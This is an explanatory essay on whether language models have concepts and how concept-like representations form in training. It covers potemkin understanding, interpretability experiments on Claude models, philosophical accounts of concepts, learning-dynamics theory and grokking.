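An exam includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject. It works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose her mistake. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant definition or example *x* as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone is a smallest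 set of items *S* for which the following holds of every interpretation that a person might have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A keystone is a set of questions that a person will get all right only if they understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it gets the whole keystone right but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

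To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model classify examples, write new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fall under the concept. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models still got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong, and misclassified about 28% of the examples (reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1). In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

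People who lose a concept usually fail more consistently across tasks. Boge cites research on patients with Alzheimer's disease, who tend to miss the same items whether the task is naming, sorting or giving definitions. One explanation is that all these tasks depend on the same representation. A model may succeed at one task and fail at another because the two don't share a representation. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"? (2026)* suggests that patterns of success and failure unlike those of any natural intelligence may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

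A definition is arguably a poor keystone, because people can also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not think a student understands the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. They therefore required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that later performance was only modestly better. But they counted a model as having understood a concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. If this means all ten, a model that was right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the measure would exaggerate small weaknesses.

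Another objection is that the tasks were so hard that people would have failed them too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. It would have been better to test people who had also given correct definitions, because the theory depends on how such people perform. Some of the right answers were also matters of judgement. For the tasks on psychological biases, experts labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

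A further test checked whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the concept applied. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which was added for this test, scored 0.03. The paper concludes that the failures reflect incoherent concepts, but that explanation fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which still failed 39% of the writing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable but mistaken interpretations, or it may have had trouble with the extra constraints in those tasks.

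An automated version of the test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, followed instructions to answer them either correctly or slightly wrongly, and graded the answers in separate queries. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades did not match the kind of answer the model had been told to write. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because it leaves out cases where the model tried to answer correctly, got the answer wrong and marked it as right. However, a model told to write a slightly wrong answer may sometimes have written a right one by accident. Marking that answer as right would count as a failure, even if the model grasped the concept.

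All these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on current ones, so the rates are not a guide to today's assistants. But the point about exams doesn't depend on the rates, and Gurnee and colleagues provide separate support for it. They removed the most active lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 across a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, the model's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, while its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. So a model can score well on MMLU despite a severe loss of the kind of reasoning we would expect from a person who did well on it.

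### Labels in working memory

Nicholas Shea's account of concepts is mainly about what they do in thinking. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates it with someone deciding whether to plant lavender by her front door. She can reason abstractly that, since lavender is a purple plant, some plants are purple. She can also picture the plant by the door, imagine the sound of bees as she leaves the house, and remember that lavender does well in a south-facing spot. According to Shea, she uses the same concept for both kinds of thinking. It is "a working memory label", an item she can hold in mind and combine with others without bringing up everything she knows about lavender. It is also an interface to that knowledge, much of which is stored in specialised systems for vision, smell, movement and emotion. Shea compares concepts to plug-and-play devices, because plugging a concept into those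 systems lets her simulate a situation.

Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they can't see, smell or pick lavender, and so can't simulate doing so. She adds that they don't seem to have anything like a long-term memory for facts about lavender, and generate each response afresh from the statistics of text. Her point about memory is weaker, because a model's weights last from one conversation to the next. When researchers swap France for China, the model produces facts about China that appear nowhere in the prompt, so something in the network must store them. Her point about the senses is harder to answer. Many current models take images as input, but recognising a photograph of lavender is not the same as imagining how a plant would look beside a particular door.

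In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current chatbots don't think in the way he describes, but doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in more than one way. A rich definition would require everything he finds in human conceptual thought, including working memory, specialised systems and control over attention. A thin definition might require only general-purpose combination, and young children, some animals and some computer systems might meet it. Systems that meet only the thin definition would lack the powerful kinds of reasoning that the other features make possible. He thinks those features help people with the frame problem, the problem of working out what is relevant to a question without going through everything they know.

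Shea also thinks it isn't obvious what counts as a specialised system. If a language model learns from text which colours are similar, it may have a representation of colour space in which it could run simulations. He leaves this open. His book begins by pointing to examples of concepts, the elements of the thoughts we have when we deliberate, so even free recombination could turn out not to be a feature of concepts. This makes his account hard to refute, but it also lets us ask about each feature separately.

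Gurnee and colleagues studied directions that resemble Shea's labels in several ways. They use the term "J-space" for the combinations of a few such directions that a layer can hold. Changing what is in the J-space can change the model's conclusions as well as its reports. For example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word was in the prompt. On 50 questions of this type, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fit the new item in 70% of trials. These swaps also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "spider" doesn't work simply by containing some of the answer "8".

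| What human conceptual thought includes, according to Shea | What the experiments found in Claude models |
|---|---|
| Labels that a thinker can hold and manipulate | Directions for words that the model can keep active during another task |
| Rich stores of information behind each label | A swapped country brought up that country's capital, language and continent |
| Working memory | About 25 directions active at once in a typical case |
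| Inhibition and control of attention | Telling the model to ignore a concept made it less active than telling it to think about it, but more active than saying nothing |
| Monitoring of one's own thinking | The model could usually name a concept that researchers had added to its activations |
| Specialised systems that run simulations | Not shown |
| A "global playground" that joins their outputs into one situation | Not tested |

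The experiments also distinguish between using information automatically and thinking with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language of the text in some other form, which is enough for writing but which it didn't use to answer the questions.

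The contrast was sharper with line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to report how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. While the model is only breaking lines, its representation of their length guides what it does, but the model doesn't reason with it, just as an English speaker uses the difference between /r/ and /l/ without reasoning with it. When the model has to report the length, the information takes a form it can use in reasoning.

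Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues describe the J-space as close to such a workspace in function. They note that human working memory holds three or four items, but that the 25 directions often overlap in meaning and may amount to about six distinct ideas. A few directions tend to be strongly active while the rest stay quiet, which they find suggestive because they would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. If that comparison holds up, it bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since training would have produced something like symbols in a network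 that nobody designed to have them.

But Gurnee and colleagues stress that a language model has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little of the recurrent activity that sustains thoughts in the brain. They also acknowledge that they found no evidence of self-contained modules with specific functions outside the J-space, which is the most important gap on Shea's account. So they may have found labels and some of the knowledge behind them, but not the specialised systems that Shea thinks the labels connect. Unless researchers extend it, the lens also covers only concepts that match a single token. It could find BRIDGE if "bridge" is one token, but not GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE.

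Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open model, so those at least are not peculiar to Claude.

### Concepts or stand-ins?

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects the many ways a thing can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it also connects features with one another in line with the facts, for instance by linking Michael Jordan to basketball. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them. Having the concept BRIDGE belongs to the lowest tier, and knowing that a particular bridge has closed belongs to the middle one.

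Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, their evidence for the lowest tier includes a feature for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Another feature, for eyes, responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen. The inputs to each feature have no surface form in common, so the features are not just responding to particular words or shapes. This is good evidence of abstraction, and it fits Ruth Millikan's idea that a concept lets a thinker keep track of the same thing through its different appearances. But it isn't evidence that the model can combine EYE with its other concepts.

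Beckmann and Queloz add a caveat to every test in this section, which is that a model with a sophisticated mechanism for a task keeps its cruder ones, such as memorised passages and rules of thumb, and may use several in parallel. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task, instead of how much language models as a class understand. In the Spanish passages, for example, the representation that the model used to name an author played no detectable part in continuing the text.

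Boge prefers to say that networks have "functional concept proxies". Roughly, a state is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it does everything the concept would do in those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. A stand-in at a board meeting is a proxy in this sense, since he can cast someone's vote but doesn't take over the rest of her job. Boge accepts that networks develop such proxies by themselves and that these proxies explain much of what networks achieve, but he gives two reasons for not calling them concepts.

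One objection to saying that networks have concepts is that using a concept sometimes involves conscious experience. A person might imagine a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides, and see that its angles always have the same sum. If a network isn't conscious, it can't reach a conclusion that way. But this shows only that some uses of TRIANGLE involve imagery. A person who can't form mental images can still have the concept and reach the same conclusion from a proof.

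His other reason is plasticity. A student who starts a course on epigenetics knowing little more than the word can spend years connecting it to other things she understands. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed measure of error can enrich its representations like this. His main example is a network that generated pictures of bedrooms. Researchers found units whose removal made particular kinds of object, such as trees, disappear from generated pictures, as well as units that produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that if the network treats smudges as part of a bedroom just as much as beds, it has probably learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

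The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. That network learned only from images and only had to produce convincing ones, so it didn't need to learn that people sleep in beds. A unit that causes smudges may also be a fault in how the network generates images, and such a fault needn't represent anything. Language models have to predict sentences about what beds are for, and the country swaps show that some of their representations have the connections that Boge found missing. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he expected that attributing concepts to networks would become easier to defend as they took in more kinds of input. His point about plasticity still has force, because a model that learns about epigenetics from a user normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

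The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, since Beckmann and Queloz claim only that features are functionally analogous to human concepts. But they would explain a model's failures differently. Suppose a model answers most questions about bridges well but gets one badly wrong. On Boge's view, the failure suggests that the model's representation of bridges lacks a connection that the concept would have. On Beckmann and Queloz's view, the representation may be fine, and the model may have used a cruder mechanism to answer that question. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the representation was active during the failure and whether strengthening it corrects the answer. Nobody ran such a check on the potemkin cases.

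### A verdict for each account

How much a failure counts against a model depends on whether understanding is the same thing as good performance or performance is only evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right 83% of the time. The other calculates ½ × g × t², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and is right only 76% of the time because it ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with performance should say that the first program understands falling better, while someone who thinks understanding depends on how a program works internally will prefer the second. Similarly, inconsistent answers count directly against a model's having concepts if concepts are abilities,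 but only indirectly if they are representations.

| Account of concepts | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts are abilities | Mixed for models of early 2025, unknown for current ones | Those models defined concepts far more reliably than they applied them |
| Camp's, and Newen and Bartels's, modest requirements | Met for some concepts | One representation of a country served several operations, and models can keep a concept active during an unrelated task |
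| Evans's full generality constraint | Not shown | The tests covered a few combinations, and many swaps failed |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity | Not shown | Some representations are reusable, but nothing yet shows that related abilities always come together |
| Shea's thin definition | Probably met for some concepts | It may require only general-purpose combination |
| Shea's rich definition | Not met on present evidence | Nobody has found the specialised systems or the simulations |
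| Elements of conscious deliberate thought, as in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science | Undecided | The J-space supports deliberate reasoning, which doesn't settle whether the model is conscious |
| Beckmann and Queloz's conceptual understanding | Met where a unifying feature does the work | Cruder mechanisms may handle other tasks |
| Boge's concepts proper | Doubtful | What a model learns in conversation doesn't normally last, although his case against meaningful connections is weaker for language models |

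These verdicts apply to particular concepts in particular models. On current evidence, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of France has a better claim to be a concept than its representation of seven. The model can use its representation of France to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents, and researchers can replace that representation with another country's and usually predict the result. They can't yet do this reliably for small numbers, although the model is good at arithmetic.

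## Why does training produce concept-like representations?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of France formed during training, without a programmer writing it. A theory of how such representations arise therefore has to explain how errors in the output lead to a reusable state in the middle of the network.

### From errors to a representation

The basic process already appears in a network with a single hidden unit. Suppose the unit's input is 1 whenever a text describes something that spans a river. The unit multiplies this input by a weight *w*, and the network multiplies the result by a second weight *v* to predict whether the text will go on to mention crossing. The prediction is therefore *vw*. If the right answer is 1 and training minimises half the squared error, each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

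change in w = η · (1 − vw) · v

change in v = η · (1 − vw) · w

Here 1 − *vw* is the remaining error. Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and both weights start at 0.1, so the prediction is 0.01. One step then adds about 0.01 to each weight. By the time both weights reach 0.5, a step adds almost 0.04. At 0.95, a step again adds only about 0.01, because little error remains. The unit's influence therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again.

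Each weight's growth depends on the other weight, so a detector becomes stronger only once later weights have begun to use it. Using the detector must also reduce the error. If texts about things that span rivers mentioned crossing no more often than other texts, the corrections would cancel out once the network had learned how often texts mention crossing in general.

A language model has far more weights and a different loss, but the process is similar. If the model gives "Bridge" a probability of 0.25 and "Bridge" comes next, the error in that token's score is 0.75. An algorithm called backpropagation traces this error back to the earlier weights. Random initial weights already register many distinctions faintly, and gradient descent strengthens those that help prediction, so training doesn't have to create detectors from nothing.

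### When sharing is cheaper than memorising

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to describe a bridge, and each makes the same 50 continuations more likely. A network that linked every description to every continuation separately would need 50,000 weights. If the descriptions all link to one unit, and that unit links to each continuation, the network needs only 1,050.

Gradient descent doesn't minimize the number of weights, so needing fewer weights can't by itself explain why training would find the shared unit. A better explanation is that the shared unit improves faster, because training on any of the 1,000 descriptions corrects its outgoing weights, while training on only one description corrects a separate link.

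A shared representation isn't always better. With two descriptions and two continuations, a network needs four weights with or without one. Some continuations also depend on exact wording. "London Bridge is falling" is usually followed by "down", and a representation of bridges does little to predict that, so memorising the phrase reduces the error more. A network can learn both, which fits Beckmann and Queloz's point that models keep crude mechanisms alongside sophisticated ones.

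### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how this kind of learning unfolds in a simple network. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to predict the item's properties. The network has one hidden layer and is linear, so its units only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything that a single layer of weights couldn't, but it changes how the network learns, because changes to one layer's weights depend on the weights in the other, as with *v* and *w*.

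In a slightly extended version of their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property the others lack: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark, and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and has a strength *s*.

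| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Canary versus salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The difference between animals and plants is stronger than the difference between canary and salmon because it involves more items. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the network starts with small random weights, it learns each mode independently, and that the mode's strength in the network at time *t* is

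a(t) = s · E / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/τ)

a₀ is the mode's small initial strength, and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is lower. At the start *E* is 1, so *a* equals a₀. Later *E* becomes huge, and *a* approaches *s*. The curve between them is S-shaped, because growth is proportional both to the strength the mode already has and to the strength it still lacks.

A mode reaches half its final strength when *E* equals s/a₀ − 1, which gives

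t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

For example, if a broad distinction has a strength of 4 and a fine one has a strength of 1, and both start at 0.01, the broad distinction is half learned at about 0.75τ and the fine one at about 2.30τ.

| Time | Broad distinction (s = 4) | Fine distinction (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.75τ | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1τ | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 2.3τ | 4.00 | 0.50 |
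| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.97 |

At time τ, the network has learned 88% of the broad distinction and 7% of the fine one. A network without a hidden layer would have learned half of each by about 0.7τ, so the order of learning depends on depth as well as on the data.

A block of 1,000 descriptions that all predict the same 50 continuations has a strength of √(1,000 × 50), or about 224. An isolated link between one description and one continuation has a strength of 1. By the same formula, if both start from the same value, the network half-learns the shared pattern about a hundred times sooner than the isolated link.

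The network learns broad modes before narrow ones, which produces some odd errors during training. Its prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from the modes. What all four items share contributes 0.25, the animal mode contributes another 0.25, and the contrast between canary and salmon contributes −0.5, so the total is zero once the network has learned every mode. But when it has learned only the broad modes, it predicts flying at 0.5 for both the salmon and the canary, because it represents both as animals and doesn't yet distinguish them. A network without a hidden layer never makes errors like this, because it learns all the modes at about the same speed.

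The hidden representation also determines how the network extends new facts to other items. Suppose we teach it that canaries have some new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. When the network has learned only the broad modes, it extends the property to salmon at full strength and to oaks at 0.21. At the end of training, it extends the property to salmon at 0.37 and to oaks at 0.14. So the representation supports a simple kind of inference, which becomes more selective as the representation becomes more detailed.

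According to Saxe and colleagues, the theory also defines prototypes precisely. An item's position in a mode measures how typical it is, and the mode's pattern of properties is an average of the items' properties weighted by typicality. Accounts of category learning face a circularity problem, because a learner needs to know which features matter in order to pick out the bridges, but can only find that out if it already knows which things are bridges. The network avoids this problem by learning the grouping of items and the pattern of properties together, starting from slight traces of each in its random weights.

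Not every category is strong enough for this to work. For simple, separate categories, Saxe and colleagues calculate a coherence score:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × [items in category × features in category] / √(all items × all features)

*p* is the probability that a member of the category has one of the category's features, and *q* is the probability that an item has a feature in any other case. If the coherence *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, so the first bracket equals 1, and the environment has 1,000 items and 1,600 features. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 of each, coherence falls to 0.71, and the network could still learn each item's features but wouldn't form a shared representation that matches the category.

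### Why concepts become directions

In a language model, many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions in activation space. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why next-token prediction might produce this pattern. The paper treats text as reflecting hidden yes-or-no variables, such as whether someone is male or royal. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is male.

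A language model computes probabilities from dot products between a vector *f* for the context *x* and a vector *g* for each possible next token. This means that

ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

If the odds of male to female are the same for royalty as for everyone else, the differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) must have the same dot product with every context that leaves gender open. The two differences therefore match in all the directions those contexts cover, so gender has a single direction within them. But the odds are rarely so constant in real text, and Jiang and colleagues accept that this condition is too strict for language in general.

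The other reason depends on gradient descent. Some contexts make the gender clear, so "king" should have a probability near zero in a sentence about a woman. The model can always bring that probability closer to zero, and reduce the loss, by making the difference between the two token vectors longer. In the long run, the difference vectors grow along one best direction, whatever their initial directions. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven hidden variables, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel.

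In Meta's LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences matched related differences between individual words better than unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. The theory can explain why a direction is a good way for a model to represent a concept. But it gives every context its own freely adjustable vector, so it doesn't explain how a transformer's layers compute the right vector for a new sentence.

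A related explanation starts with which words occur near each other. It applies most directly to word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, report that Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2025) derived the vectors that such models learn from a table of co-occurrence scores. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, the score is

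[P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

If "bridge" and "river" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their score is (3 − 1) / [½(3 + 1)], or 1. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, the score is 0. Like the table of animals and plants, the table of scores splits into patterns of different strengths, and the strongest patterns give the coordinates of the word vectors.

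This theory explains some of the shapes that researchers have found in models' representations. If gender changes which words appear nearby in the same way for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", the four words' vectors form a parallelogram. If words vary continuously, as the months do with the seasons, the theory predicts that their vectors form smooth shapes such as circles.

Nava and Wyart extended the approach to hierarchies. Words that are close together in WordNet, a database that classifies word meanings, tend to occur together more often. The curve they fitted to words for organisms falls from a score of 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, to 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart. They proved that this pattern alone is enough for the strongest components after the first to separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, and for weaker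 ones to separate finer branches. They found this arrangement in word2vec and in the output token vectors of Google's Gemma 2B.

If co-occurrence is enough to produce a hierarchy of directions, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model reasons with it. Nava and Wyart make this point about earlier work by Kiho Park and colleagues, who had explained a similar arrangement by the functions it would serve. The theory is narrower than its success in Gemma suggests. It covers only one vector per word, and the tests left out ambiguous words, so it doesn't explain how a model represents "bridge" differently in a sentence about cards than in one about rivers.

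A direction is more useful for recombination if it stays the same in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how this consistency develops during training. For OLD, we could compare the direction from new bridges to old bridges with the direction from new shops to old shops. A cosine of 1 would mean that the network represents age in the same way for both. In their linear network with one hidden layer, the final cosine is

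(1 − r) / (1 + r), where r = √(ν_in × ν_out)

ν_in for the inputs and ν_out for the targets each compare the part of the data in which age works differently for bridges and shops with the part in which it works the same way. If ν_in is 0.25 and ν_out is 0.04, *r* is 0.1 and the final cosine is about 0.82.

On this theory, if a network starts with very small weights, the consistency of a concept's direction can come close to 1 long before the end of training and then fall. This happens because the network first learns the stronger pattern that bridges and shops share, and only later learns the differences between them.

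Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide non-linear networks with one hidden layer. They proved that two common kinds of non-linear function can weaken the alignment between directions but never strengthen it. As a test, they removed the non-linear function from one block of Google's Gemma 4 and measured directions for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. The directions became more consistent for all 18 concepts. Probes trained on those directions generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was about one percentage point.

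### What kind of learning is this?

Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that the success of AI partly vindicates associationism, the old view that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. His two main reasons are that networks learn language, images and games by essentially the same method, gradient descent on errors, and that they improve by many small corrections. Such learning resembles an influential model of animal conditioning, in which an animal adjusts its expectations in proportion to its surprise.

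The method needs targets, but people don't have to provide them. In language modelling, the target is the next token. In image generation, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. Game-playing systems can learn to predict how promising a position is, using their own later estimates as targets. Rothschild thinks finding such targets was as important to recent progress as faster computers and more data.

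Jerry Fodor claimed that nobody could learn a basic concept. He thought learning meant testing hypotheses. To learn BRIDGE, a learner would have to test a hypothesis such as "these things are bridges", which already requires BRIDGE. Gradient descent avoids this problem because the network doesn't have to state any hypothesis. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, a weak, accidental sensitivity to a category grows because it reduces error. This is an answer to Fodor's claim, though a defender of Fodor could deny that the network has acquired a concept.

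Rothschild accepts that associationism leaves out a lot. A trained model can reason through a problem step by step, which isn't associative learning, although associative learning produced the ability. Shared learning methods are also compatible with innate structure. And networks depend on architectures the associationists never imagined, such as attention layers. His description of learning is deliberately abstract, so it classifies the process without explaining how any particular concept forms.

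In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner gives architecture a larger role. He begins with John Locke's puzzle about the general idea of a triangle, which has to cover triangles of every shape although no triangle has every shape. George Berkeley ridiculed the idea, and he and David Hume proposed that we reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest. But they couldn't explain how the mind picks suitable examples, and Hume attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

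Buckner bases his answer on convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images. These networks apply the same small detectors all over a picture, and many then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. If a detector for arches gives responses of 0, 3 and 0 at three neighbouring places, the network keeps the 3. If the arch moves slightly and the responses become 0, 0 and 3, it still keeps the 3. Repeating such steps through many layers produces representations that change less and less with position, size and angle. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction". The network transforms different pictures until their representations are alike, so it doesn't need an impossible picture with every shape at once. He argues that the process can also run the other way, from a category to particular examples.

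His account complements the theories about error. Training determines which differences between pictures are worth ignoring, and the architecture makes some of them, such as position, easy to ignore. The details don't carry over to text models, because they have no equivalent of sliding an arch across a picture. But text models also have to represent different descriptions of the same thing in similar ways.

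### What the theories leave out

Linear networks can't learn some ordinary distinctions. A ship can pass a drawbridge when the bridge is up, and a car can pass when it is down. If the inputs are whether the bridge is up and whether the traveller is a ship, no linear network can predict who can pass, because the effect of each input depends on the other. Adding layers doesn't help, because deep linear networks can represent only linear mappings (*Make Haste Slowly*, 2025). The network Saxe and colleagues studied also receives a separate input for each item, so it never has to identify a canary from a picture or a sentence. Much of what a language model has to learn is this kind of identification.

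The order of learning may not carry over either. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that the exact solution requires squared error, unrelated inputs and small initial weights. A simplified model of next-token prediction learned all the components at the same time when it was trained on a reweighted squared error, so broad distinctions don't have to come first in every network. Yang and colleagues' theory covers one non-linear layer, but they say it is difficult to extend to deep non-linear networks. Nobody has an exact theory of how a full-sized transformer acquires even one concept.

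Even for the simple network, the theory predicts the pattern of similarities between items but not which units will carry it. Rotating the hidden layer's activations and adjusting the outgoing weights to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged. The theory can therefore explain why a network comes to distinguish animals from plants without identifying what carries that distinction in a particular network.

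A distinction can also be useful without being a representation with content. The equations apply to a table of numbers, and they give the same modes whether its columns stand for bridges or for reports about bridges. A theory that bases content on selection could use this learning history, but it would still have to establish what training selected for. Buckner avoids the question by limiting his claim to a system's own way of grouping things. He doesn't try to explain concepts in Frege's sense, which different thinkers can share and which have objective standards of correctness.

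## What has been seen when concepts form during training?

No theory yet covers a full-sized transformer, but researchers can watch one learn by saving copies of its weights during training, called checkpoints, and running the same tests on each. If a network fails a test at step 500 and passes it at step 1,000, they know roughly when it changed, but not why. To find a cause, they usually have to change the training and see whether that affects what the network learns or when it learns it.

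Most of this research uses "concept" in a thin sense, in which it can mean a colour, a part of speech or any number calculable from a chess position. The results are therefore mainly about how representations form, and few test whether a network can reason with them.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that learned all their training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly got those right too. They called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

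In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network, a one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got all the pairs it trained on right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to almost 100%.

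The network adds by rotating. It turns each number *a* into the cosine and sine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and *k* is a frequency. It then combines the results for *a* and *b* using the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

and the matching one for sines, which amounts to making one rotation after the other. Each possible answer *c* gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

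cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is too high by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. But if all five frequencies count equally, that answer scores only about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, the loss fell.

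Once they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. One measure is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, which falls as the algorithm takes shape. Another is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

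| Phase | Epochs | Accuracy on new pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Low | The network memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | The algorithm gradually takes over from memory on the training pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

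The network had formed most of its algorithm for addition before its test score rose at about epoch 10,000. Until then, the remains of the memorised answers spoiled its output on new pairs.

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives this process. This standard technique shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the algorithm does, so once the algorithm works, weight decay removes the memorised answers. In their tests, networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok, and networks without it or some other form of regularisation (a method of discouraging overfitting) didn't grok at all. With enough training data, the loss on new pairs fell together with the loss on training pairs, so there was no delay.

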